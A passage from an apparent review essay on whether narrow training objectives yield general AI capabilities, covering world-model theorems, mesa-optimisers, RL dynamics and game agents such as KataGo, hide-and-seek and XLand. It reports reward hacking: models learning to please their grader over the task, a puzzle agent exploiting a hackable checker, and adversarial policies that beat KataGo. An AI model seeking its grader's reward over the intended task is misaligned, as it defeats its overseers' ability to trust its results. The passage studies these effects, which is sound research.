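The reply also applies to pure mathematics. Whether a proof is valid depends on axioms and rules of inference. If a system is rewarded only for valid proofs, thinking about people, governments or computer networks does not increase its reward, so training does not encourage such thoughts. This is a strong argument that a system that started with only formal mathematics would know little about the outside world.

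The argument that training in a closed domain like mathematics won't teach an AI about the outside world has three weaknesses. First, developers often start with a pretrained language model, which already contains a great deal of knowledge about the world. Second, a closed domain can still be hard in Gillen and Barnett's sense, and their examples of hard tasks include proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Training on research mathematics might therefore build general problem-solving methods without any knowledge of the world to apply them to. Third, the training set-up may be less closed than the subject. Gillen and Barnett describe an AI that learns to solve puzzles when the program checking its solutions can be hacked. If a proof checker has a similar flaw, thinking about the checker does earn reward.

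### What each side would expect to see

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the two sides using different examples. The critics mostly discuss board games and systems with one fixed kind of output, while their opponents discuss forests, kitchens and the search for a cure for cancer. The table shows what each side's arguments imply for the same cases.

| What developers train a system to do | What the critics would expect | What their opponents would expect |
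|---|---|---|
| Play Go, from scratch | Excellent play that a small change of rules upsets | Much the same: specialised abilities only |
| Prove theorems, from scratch | Success on problems like those in training, failure on unfamiliar mathematics | If the problems are varied enough, methods that work on unfamiliar mathematics too, but little knowledge of the world |
| Earn one simple reward in an open environment | Good results where training was dense and a long tail of failures elsewhere | Perception, planning and social skills that nobody rewarded separately |
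| Run a large research project | People constantly stepping in to deal with surprises | Failure, unless the system can solve new problems and learn new skills by itself |

Chollet disagrees most sharply with Silver and colleagues about open environments. Chollet holds that developers who want generality must optimise for it directly, whereas Silver and colleagues expect it to emerge as a by-product of pursuing almost any reward. Human evolution gives Silver and colleagues some support. As Chollet notes, human bodies evolved for running on the savanna, yet people climb Everest and swim across lakes. Chollet attributes this to evolution necessarily favouring adaptability, but Silver and colleagues could say the same of any reward in a sufficiently varied world.

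Researchers could use Chollet's measure to settle the matter. They could train an agent on one reward in an open environment, then give it and an untrained copy the same unrelated task. If the trained agent needed much less practice than the copy, the single reward would have built a general ability. If it needed just as much, the result would support the critics, however well the agent had done in its own environment.

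## What theory says a training objective forces a system to learn

Silver and colleagues argued from examples that pursuing one reward in a rich environment takes many abilities. One of these is predicting how the environment will respond to actions. For this ability, theorists can go beyond examples and prove that any agent good enough at certain tasks must contain a world model, even though building one isn't part of any of the tasks. This matters for step 2, the claim that training builds only what the objective rewards.

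Long before today's neural networks, people disagreed about whether a system needs a model of the world to behave intelligently. Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without storing any picture of its surroundings. By contrast, the *good regulator theorem* of 1970 purports to show that anything able to control a system is in some sense a model of it. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that this theorem proves very little, because a controller that took the same action in every state could count as a model, and they prove a stronger result.

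### Environments, goals and failure rates

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, there is a fixed probability P that the next state will be s′. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities, with a limit on how far wrong each can be. Anyone with these estimates could simulate the environment.

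The agent receives a goal and chooses actions based on that goal and everything that has happened so far. The simplest goal is to reach a particular state, either at the next step or eventually. Longer goals consist of n sub-goals that the agent must reach in order, and a goal can also offer alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, which takes a fixed series of actions that all have to work, or find an engineer and report the fault. To do well, the robot has to weigh the difficulty of the repair against the chance of finding an engineer.

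The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate δ limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent:

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × highest achievable probability of success

If the best possible robot would succeed 60% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 has to succeed at least 54% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this kind of bound for every goal with up to n sub-goals. It assumes nothing about how developers built or trained the agent.

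### How an agent's choices reveal what it has learned

Suppose a lever sometimes opens a hatch, and an outsider wants to know how often. The outsider offers an agent two goals and makes it commit to one before it starts. With either goal, the agent pulls the lever 100 times. It achieves the first goal if the hatch opens at most r times, and the second if the hatch opens more than r times. The agent can't affect how the pulls turn out, so its best strategy is to choose the goal it is more likely to achieve.

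When r is 0, "more than r" is the better choice unless the lever hardly ever works, and when r is 100, "at most r" always succeeds. As the outsider raises r, a perfect agent switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches the median number of openings, which is about 100P. If the agent switches at 70, the outsider can infer that the lever works about 70% of the time. By repeating this for every state and action, the outsider can recover the whole world model from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent.

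An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late. Near the median, the two goals are about equally likely to succeed, so the agent loses little by picking the worse one. Longer goals reduce this problem, because over more pulls the share of openings settles closer to P and a wrong choice becomes more costly. If P̂ is the outsider's estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

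The table works this out for a few cases.

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Sub-goals n | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.02 |

With two sub-goals, the limit on error is useless, because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 can never be wrong by more than 0.5. With 501 sub-goals, the estimate has to fall between about 0.47 and 0.53. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. But if it achieves that rate over 501 sub-goals, its choices must encode a model about as accurate as that of a far more reliable agent with 51 sub-goals. The guarantee is weak for rare events. When P is 0.01, the permitted error is twice P, so the agent may not have learned that the event happens at all.

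Richens and colleagues also tested agents that break the theorem's assumptions, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals, consistent with the formula. This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on the strict assumptions, although 20 states is a tiny environment and the paper leaves more scalable procedures to future work.

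### Why immediate goals don't require a world model

A second theorem shows that an agent can be optimal without any world model if it pursues only goals it must reach at the very next step. To turn on a light immediately, for example, the agent only has to pick the switch most likely to work. It makes the same choice whether that switch works 30% or 90% of the time, so no procedure could recover the probabilities from its choices. The agent might still contain a world model.

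The theorem is about choosing actions, so it doesn't directly apply to language model pretraining, which scores the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. The score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. This average is lowest when the model gives every possible token its true probability, so ranking the right token first isn't enough. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, adds that text contains extensive descriptions of events, actions and their consequences, so learning to predict it may teach a model about those too.

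### From simple tasks to any task in the same environment

The proof needs only simple either-or choices like the one about the lever, not every goal with n sub-goals. Richens and colleagues infer that learning certain sets of simple tasks implies enough knowledge, in principle, to do *any* task in that environment. They suggest this as an explanation of emergent capabilities, because an agent has to learn a world model to do well across its training tasks and can then use that model for tasks that training never included.

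Within a single environment, this is a serious objection to step 3, the claim that what a system learns in training does not transfer to other tasks. A robot that made such choices well throughout a factory would contain the information needed to work out how to sabotage the factory, even if its developers had trained it only to fetch and carry.

The words "in principle" cover a large gap, however. The theorem establishes that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent plans with it. The information also covers only the environment in question. A perfect model of a Go board has nothing in it about chemistry. Nor does the theorem apply to an ordinary Go program, which has a single goal, because recovering all the probabilities takes choices made for many different goals. (Researchers have found world models inside some game-playing networks, but by examining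 the networks.)

The theorem also assumes that an agent can see its whole environment, which isn't true of most real environments. A household robot, for example, sees one room at a time and has to infer the rest from what it has already observed. Zhu gives a general framework for agents that do this, but Richens and colleagues say it isn't clear what such an agent would have to learn about the parts of the environment it cannot see. An agent that copes with new goals may also fail when the environment changes, since coping with that can require knowing what causes what. If two dials always move together, an agent could plan well without knowing which one drives the other, but it would need to know once somebody disconnected one of them.

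The theorem also implies that a system that has had no way to learn how an environment works can't be reliable at long tasks there. This supports the inference from narrow training to narrow capabilities. A model trained only on protein structures has no information about computer networks, so it could not carry out a long intrusion into one. This lack of information is a much better reason for confidence than the name of the objective. But it doesn't rule out harm that takes only one step, such as proposing a toxic molecule, because immediate goals don't require a world model.

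### When training might produce a planner

A system that contains a world model may or may not search it for good plans. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) discuss when training would produce a system that searches, which they call a *mesa-optimiser*. Such a system internally compares possible actions or plans and picks those that score best on its own objective, which may differ from the training objective. They worry mainly about what a mesa-optimiser would be disposed to do, but internal search is also a capability that could serve many tasks.

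They expect search to be likelier when the tasks are varied, and they use a simple calculation to explain why. Training can do a fixed amount of work, B. It can spend this on rules for particular situations or on a search procedure that helps in all of them. If there are N kinds of situation and training spends x on the search procedure, performance in each situation is

(B − x)/N + f(x)

where f(x) is what the search procedure contributes. A rule for one situation is no help in the others, so the value of rules falls as N grows. To take an invented case, let B = 100 and f(x) = √x. The best x is 1 when there are two kinds of situation and 25 when there are ten. With twenty, training does best to spend the entire 100 on search.

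Training is also more likely to produce a network that runs its own search if it favours compact solutions, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules. The network has to be big and flexible enough to run a search, and training has to be able to reach that point through a series of small improvements. Penalising long computations makes learned search less likely. Supplying the search from outside, as DeepMind's engineers did for AlphaZero, might do the same, since learning one is then less useful.

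None of this has been proved, and the calculation assumes that rules for one situation are useless in others, which is seldom quite true. The argument also gives some support to people who rely on narrow training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could make internal search less likely by training many systems on restricted tasks instead of one system on everything.

### Why the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't settle the matter

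A sceptic might argue that the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert published in 1996, rules out general learners. According to the theorem, all learning algorithms do equally well on cases they haven't seen, averaged over every possible problem, so a learner that does better than chance on some problems must do worse than chance on others. Suppose a learner sees the digits 0, 1, 0 and has to predict the fourth digit, which is also 0 or 1. If both are equally likely, no method of prediction is better than tossing a coin.

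The average, though, includes every conceivable world, and in nearly all of them the data is noise. A dangerous system only has to work in the real world, where the same physics applies everywhere and many computers run the same software. A learner that exploits those regularities can do well at a huge range of real tasks, even if it does badly in imaginary worlds. This is also consistent with the result from Richens and colleagues, because their agent has to do well in one environment at a time, and that environment has fixed rules.

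The theorem is useful for step 2 because it shows that training examples alone never determine what a learner will do on a new case. That also depends on the learner's *inductive bias*, meaning the kinds of pattern it tends to pick up when several would fit the data. Two networks trained with the same objective and data could therefore end up with different abilities.

### Whether a trained model satisfies its objective

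Researchers often describe a trained model as if it simply did whatever minimises its loss. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call this the *objective satisfaction assumption*. It would hold if a model could represent any function at all, if the training data matched the situations the model will meet in use, and if developers had unlimited computing power to find the best solution. In practice all three conditions fail, and the model's extra loss, compared with the best possible function, is a sum of three errors:

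extra loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because the model is finite. Estimation error comes from training on a limited and often biased sample, and optimisation error comes from stopping training before it finds the best available solution. The assumption fails if any of these errors is above zero.

Taken literally, this result is weak. An image classifier that mislabelled one photo in a billion would violate the assumption, and arguments from narrow training don't require a perfect model. Approximation and optimisation errors also mostly make a model worse at its own task, which is no reason to expect it to gain other abilities.

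Estimation error is more relevant because it changes what training favours. Many different functions fit a finite set of examples, and training may find one that developers did not intend. Maier and colleagues mention an image model that learned to associate insects with leafy backgrounds, so it could fail when an insect appeared elsewhere. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

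Neither of these systems became more general than its developers expected. Both learned a shortcut, as Mitchell and Chollet would have predicted. Maier and colleagues trace such shortcuts to a bias towards simple solutions, but say that the same bias can favour internal world models and the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. The bias can therefore make a model narrower or broader than its objective suggests. The outcome presumably depends on whether a simple shortcut is available, and shortcuts are harder to find when the training data is varied.

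Maier and colleagues also argue that developers should limit how hard they optimise general-purpose systems, because optimising a flawed objective hard enough could lead to loss of control. That argument depends on further premises about what the systems would pursue, so it concerns their disposition.

The same reward can also have different effects depending on what a model has already learned and how long the training problems are. *Select and Improve* (2026) distinguishes two effects of RL on a language model's reasoning: strategy selection, in which the model learns which of its existing reasoning patterns suits which problem, and strategy improvement, in which the patterns themselves get better. For models whose earlier training included both forward and backward reasoning, RL on easy problems produced only selection, while RL on harder problems of six to nine steps produced both. Selection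 also relied on diverse reasoning in the earlier data.

### Why varied reinforcement learning favours general strategies

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common in a model during RL. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures behind these changes, and the researchers tested it on several RL set-ups. It predicts that making training more varied, with the amount of computation held fixed, will give an advantage to strategies that work across environments.

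Training in more environments plausibly favors general strategies over narrow ones. Suppose 10,000 training attempts are spread roughly evenly across environments, and compare a trick that works in only one environment with a strategy that works in all of them. With 10 environments, the trick has about 1,000 chances to earn reward. With 1,000 environments, it has about 10. The general strategy has 10,000 chances in both cases. But this advantage depends on learning carrying over between environments. If the model had to learn the general strategy afresh in each one, variety would not help it.

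The example that most concerns safety researchers is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, whatever the task was meant to be. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post built on a toy mathematical model, reached a similar conclusion. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the training is varied enough. When initial rarity and training variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where reward-seeking dominates from those where it doesn't, so each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, variety has to rise by about the same factor.

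The same reasoning applies to skills as well as to dispositions such as reward-seeking. Planning ahead, checking an answer and finding out how an unfamiliar tool works are useful in many environments, so varied training should favour them too. If so, a developer who adds environments to make a model better at its job also strengthens the pressure to learn skills that are useful outside that job.

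Evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different points in one RL run and taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often chose what the grader favored. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Both results may be right, since the models and their training differed in many ways. Neither experiment isolates the effect of variety in training environments, so neither is a good test of the prediction. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same amount of computation but different numbers of environments.

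### Two ways to train a model "only for mathematics"

These arguments differ in how much they prove, but they focus on similar features of training. Two hypothetical training runs show how little can be inferred from the name of the objective. Both reward a model only for correct answers to math problems.

| Feature | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of goals | One type of equation | Thousands of types of problem, plus writing and debugging code |
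| Length of horizon | One answer, scored at once | Hundreds of actions before any reward |
| Richness of environment | The equation itself | A computer with files, other programs and a network connection |
| Starting point | An untrained network | A pretrained language model |

None of the theory gives much reason to expect general capability from the first run, because the model is not trained on the varied problems that would favour search, and it learns nothing about the outside world.

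In the second run, by contrast, a model that became reliable at long and varied tasks on that computer would need to have learned a good deal about how files, programs and networks respond to its actions. An attacker needs much the same knowledge. The reward doesn't specify any of it. Richens and colleagues' proof doesn't strictly cover this case, because the model can't see everything on the machine, but its reasoning suggests the same conclusion.

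A Go program falls between the two. Its games last hundreds of moves, so its horizon is long, but it has only one goal and its environment is limited to the board.

The theory doesn't specify how many environments are too many, or whether a horizon of 500 steps is dangerous when one of 50 was not. But a developer could report the number and kinds of environment, the typical number of actions before a reward, and the tools available to the model without publishing any training data. An outsider would learn more from that than from the words "trained for mathematics".

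## Game-playing agents trained from scratch

A pretrained model has so many abilities that it is hard to tell which ones a later, narrower objective added. Agents that start as untrained networks and learn only by playing a game avoid this problem, because nearly everything they can do must have come from playing it.

### One learning method, a new network for each game

Between 2016 and 2020 DeepMind published three game-playing programs, each needing less human help than the one before. AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. AlphaZero started with only the rules. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) says it beat world-champion programs at chess, shogi and Go. MuZero learned its own model of how each game responds to moves and used it to plan.

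KataGo, an open-source Go program, trains in much the same way as AlphaZero. Its network mainly outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search procedure uses both to explore likely continuations before the program moves. The program plays a huge number of games against itself, and training adjusts the move probabilities towards the moves the search preferred and the win estimate towards the actual results. As the network improves, the search gets stronger and gives the network better moves to imitate.

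Engineers can apply this recipe to other board games, such as chess, by changing the rules and the board format. The trained network is much less flexible, because its inputs describe a Go board and its outputs are moves on that board. As DeepMind put it, AlphaZero "still trained separately on each game" and could not learn another without starting from scratch. The same was true of the best-known agents for Atari, StarCraft II and Dota 2.

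AlphaZero is a general algorithm, but none of the networks it produced is a general agent. A general agent would be a single network that played chess, shogi and Go, or at least learned shogi faster after training on chess. A trained chess network poses little risk of misuse. The algorithm deserves more thought, since people could use it to train a specialized network for a harmful task if they had a good simulator and a clear way to score performance.

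### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a simple trick

These programs' skill can be uneven even within their own game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained networks only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. These adversaries could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, but they had no access to its weights.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. The team then blocked this trick and trained a second adversary with about 14% as much computation as KataGo. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed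 only one move before the capture.

The adversaries lose even to amateur Go players, but the ring trick is simple enough for a person to copy. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time, in one case after giving it a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's. Each defence worked well against the old attacks but failed against newly trained ones. The table gives some win rates from both studies. "Visits" measure how much the program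 searches before each move, and Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2023, with some practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more such practice | 65,536 | 56% |
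| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helps, but searching 10 million visits can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The defences also made attacks take more computing power, so Wang and colleagues think that enough training of this kind might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. Tseng and colleagues say that people find these variations about equally easy to defend against, whereas what KataGo learned about one did not carry over smoothly to the next.

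These results support Chollet's and Mitchell's warnings about high scores. KataGo had played far more Go than any person, yet it had not learned a feature of the board that amateurs pick up easily. If its knowledge doesn't extend from one ring of stones to another, there is little reason to expect it to extend to other subjects.

Brittleness is less reassuring when an attacker can choose the task. A hacking program that failed against a few unusual computers could still break into all the others. The adversaries are also a small reason to doubt step 4, the claim that only general systems are dangerous. They are even narrower than KataGo, but they found flaws that, as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited in about three years of public use.

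Agents trained by self-play are also fragile in games other than Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports attacks on agents that had learned small poker games and a few others. An adversary removed some of the agent's most important actions. In the poker games, its advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531, and further training did not help the agents recover. This is a harsher test than Wang and colleagues' because a normal opponent can't take away a player's moves.

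### Hide-and-seek agents and the tools they learned to use

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had an objective as simple as winning at Go, but a more varied environment. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, rooms, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step the hiders scored +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers scored the opposite. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40% of each game, when neither team scored. The only other scoring was a penalty for leaving the play area, so agents gained nothing directly by touching a box or a ramp.

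At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to use a ramp to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were locking the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and "surf" on it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along while standing on a box it was holding. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

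A defender of step 2, the claim that training builds only what the objective rewards, could argue that the objective did reward using ramps and boxes, because they helped agents hide or seek. That is true, but it makes step 2 much less useful for prediction. The people who wrote the reward did not foresee box surfing, so knowing the objective was not enough to predict what training would build.

Step 3, the claim that skills do not transfer to other tasks, held up better. Baker and colleagues gave the trained agents five new tasks with the same controls and types of object, and let them train further on each. They compared them with untrained agents and with agents that had earlier earned rewards for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks:

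- locking a box and returning to the starting point
- locking four boxes in an order they had to discover
- placing boxes on marked sites.

On a test of counting boxes that had moved out of sight, the hide-and-seek agents did slightly worse than the explorers. On the last task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they reached the same score as the untrained agents but learned slightly more slowly, even though shelters had been central to their game for hundreds of millions of rounds. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse, and that the gains on the other tasks came from better ways of representing the scene. Most of the comparisons used only three training runs, so the small differences are uncertain, but a large transfer effect would probably have been visible.

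### XLand, where the goals vary too

A hide-and-seek agent plays in many layouts but always has the same goal, whereas DeepMind's XLand varies the goals as well. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes an XLand task as a combination of a three-dimensional world, a game and a set of other players. The game gives each player a goal made of simple conditions joined by "and" and "or", such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The available conditions allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games. An agent sees the world from its own position, receives a description of its goal, and earns one point for every step on which the goal is met. A round lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

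Training on a fixed mix of these tasks did not work, so the researchers kept adjusting the mix so that tasks were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that point. They also trained five generations of agents, each of which learned partly by imitating the best agent of the previous generation. According to DeepMind, each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

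The researchers then tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks held out of training. It scored at least one point on 95% of them, and the rest were impossible even for people. One point out of 900 is a low standard, however. The average score is a more demanding measure, and it was 585 on 42 handwritten tasks, which included versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

The agent once reached a high platform by throwing objects around until a slab landed where it could serve as a ramp, but it failed at tasks that needed several ramps. It also fell into chasms with no way out, which the training worlds did not have. In another task, a player was following the agent, but the agent never worked out that it could therefore lead the player to a certain spot.

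About 30 minutes of extra training on individual hand-written tasks made a big difference. Stooke and colleagues compared the agent with one that started untrained and had the same amount of practice. The percentages below are shares of the 900-point maximum.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained agent after 30 minutes of practice | 9% |
| XLand agent with no practice on the task | 39% |
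| XLand agent after 30 minutes of practice | 77% |

This is close to the comparison Chollet's measure calls for. The XLand agent needed far less practice, so its training had built something it could reuse. The tasks were related to its training, though. The result also doesn't show whether a single reward would have been enough, as Silver and colleagues expect, because DeepMind's researchers used an enormous range of goals and chose which agents to keep partly by how many tasks they could handle. They were more or less optimising for generality directly, as Chollet recommends.

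### Learning a new task within minutes

Two years later, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team made the tasks harder to learn in advance. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes an expanded XLand with extra rules, many of them hidden from the player. For instance, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The agent gets several attempts at the same task and remembers earlier ones, but its network's weights no longer change. Any improvement between attempts therefore comes from what the agent has found out about that task.

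The single-player version of this Adaptive Agent trained on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. With more attempts, it improved on over 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks. It tended to try different combinations of objects until one worked, and on later attempts it went to the right objects more directly. It improved about as quickly as human players on 30 hand-written tasks, although the humans complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores.

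The Adaptive Agent is strong evidence against step 3 within its own environment. Its most useful skill, learning from trial and error, worked on tasks with unfamiliar rules. Training had rewarded that skill across many tasks by giving the agent repeated attempts at each, so it wasn't an accidental by-product of learning one game.

### Board positions inside a network that saw only moves

Researchers cannot tell from performance alone what a network has learned internally, so they often use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activity, but the network may not be using it. Researchers can check this with an *intervention*, in which they change the activity and see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

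The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small network of the same general type as a language model. It learned to predict the next move from lists of Othello moves, without seeing a board or the rules. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that probes could recover the board position from the network's activity, and that changing this internal representation of the board changed the moves it predicted. A follow-up, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), found that the network represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the current player, rather than as black or white. The researchers could control its predictions by adding simple vectors to this representation.

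The training data mattered as well as the objective. Othello-GPT developed very different internal representations when trained on championship games than when trained on computer-generated ones, even though both versions learned to predict the next move. The amount of data also differs greatly between the two kinds. The datasets in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) contain 132,588 championship games and almost 24 million computer-generated ones.

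These findings count against a strict reading of step 2, since nobody rewarded Othello-GPT for tracking the board. But "world model" has a weaker meaning here than in the theorem by Richens and colleagues, who required estimates of how the environment responds to actions. *MetaOthello* (2026) explains that interpretability researchers use the term for an internal representation from which they can reconstruct the current state. A network could represent the current board without simulating what happens several moves later.

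*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) trained some networks only to predict chess moves and others also to make the board easy for a probe to read. The extra training raised the probe's accuracy from 88% to 100% for one dataset, but it had little effect on how well the networks withstood opponents that tried to push them into mistakes. Probes alone are therefore weak evidence about ability, and the interventions on Othello-GPT are more convincing.

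### A Sokoban agent that learned to plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error over 250 million steps. Its designers had given it neither an explicit model of the game nor a search procedure, but its network ran three rounds of internal computation before each move.

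The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either prediction could be "never". Probes that read the agent's internal activity did far better than probes that saw only the board, so the agent was representing its own future moves. Together, the predictions form a plan, usually a set of connected paths from boxes to targets.

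Bush and colleagues could also observe how the agent formed these plans. It extended paths forward from boxes and backward from targets, worked on several at once, and sometimes abandoned an obvious route when it turned out to be blocked. By changing the plan inside the network, the researchers could steer the agent into carrying out the new one. The agent began forming plans at about the same stage of training as it began to benefit from extra thinking time.

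Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network is more likely to learn its own search if its designers do not supply one. This agent fits that suggestion, though one case is a weak test. The agent also shows that an objective as narrow as solving box puzzles can produce planning, which people usually think of as a general ability.

The way the agent plans is much less general. Its plan consists of directions on an eight-by-eight grid, and the network stores the information for each square at a matching position. There is no obvious way to give this network a problem other than a Sokoban level, let alone have it plan a cyberattack. Othello-GPT is limited in the same way, because its internal board represents only the 64 squares of an Othello board.

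### How breadth of ability followed breadth of environment

Arranged by the variety of their training, the agents form a rough progression.

| Agent | What varied in training | Ability beyond the training tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Positions within one game | None in other games without training again from scratch |
| Hide-and-seek agents | Layouts, team sizes and opponents' strategies, with one fixed goal per team | Slight gains on three of five related tasks |
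| XLand agent | Goals, worlds and other players | Scored on every feasible test task and learned harder ones quickly |
| Adaptive Agent | Goals, worlds and hidden rules | Improved on most unseen tasks within a few attempts |

The progression is suggestive, but the agents differed in more than the variety of their training. The hide-and-seek network had 1.6 million parameters, while the single-player Adaptive Agent had 353 million and a much better memory. The Adaptive Agents Team also ran a more controlled comparison, training networks of two sizes on a pool of either 200 million or 25 billion tasks. At the same size, networks trained on the larger pool did better on unseen tasks, especially those that were hardest for them, and the larger networks benefited more. This supports the prediction that varied training favours general strategies, though it covers only one family of tasks.

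Researchers often can't extend this comparison to more recent game agents, because those agents are not trained from scratch. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind announced in November 2025, follows instructions in many video games, but it is built on Gemini. If it plays a new game well, that may be because of what Gemini learned from text and images rather than what SIMA 2 learned by playing.

The agents trained from scratch also stayed within the limits of their environments. For example, people could solve a hand-written task that required using one object to move another, but the Adaptive Agent could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand. The agent's 25 billion training tasks were varied, but they all consisted of moving coloured shapes around a simulated space, so none could have taught it anything about software or chemistry.

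## Language models: one simple objective applied to broad data

Internet text covers software, chemistry and almost everything else that the game worlds leave out. Because a language model is trained to predict what people wrote on all of these subjects, next-word prediction is the main test case for whether a narrow training objective builds general dangerous capabilities.

### What it takes to predict the next word

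Each of these sentences lacks its last word:

- Maria had 17 eggs and used 9 of them, so the number left was ...
- The ferry left Dover and docked ninety minutes later in ...
- Ana asked what was in the bag. Tom pushed it behind the sofa and said it was ...

Most readers would supply "8", "Calais" and "nothing". Grammar only narrows the choice to a number in the first sentence and a place in the second. To do better, a model has to subtract, use the fact that Calais is the port across the Channel from Dover, and infer that Tom probably has something to hide.

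Suppose a model that has learned only grammar gives "8" a probability of 0.1, and one that can subtract gives it 0.9. The loss on that word, −ln p, falls from 2.30 to 0.11, so training favours learning to subtract, although nobody set that as a goal. If a sum like this turns up once in every thousand words, learning to subtract lowers the average loss by only about 0.002.

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the same objective as data compression. Storing a token to which the model gave probability p takes at least −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of one half needs one bit and a token with a probability of 1/1,024 needs ten. A model that predicts better can therefore store the same text in a smaller file. Learning any regularity in the world that leaves a trace in writing saves some bits, whatever its subject.

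Step 2 may well be true of such a model and still rule out little, as with the hide-and-seek agents, because the objective rewards anything that helps predict text and nobody has a list of what that includes.

How broad a model's capabilities become depends on its training data. Like language models, Othello-GPT learned to predict the next token, but its tokens were Othello moves, and it learned only Othello. Evo 2 predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence and cannot write English. These comparisons show the effect of data more clearly than the ones between game-playing agents, because the objective stays the same while the data changes.

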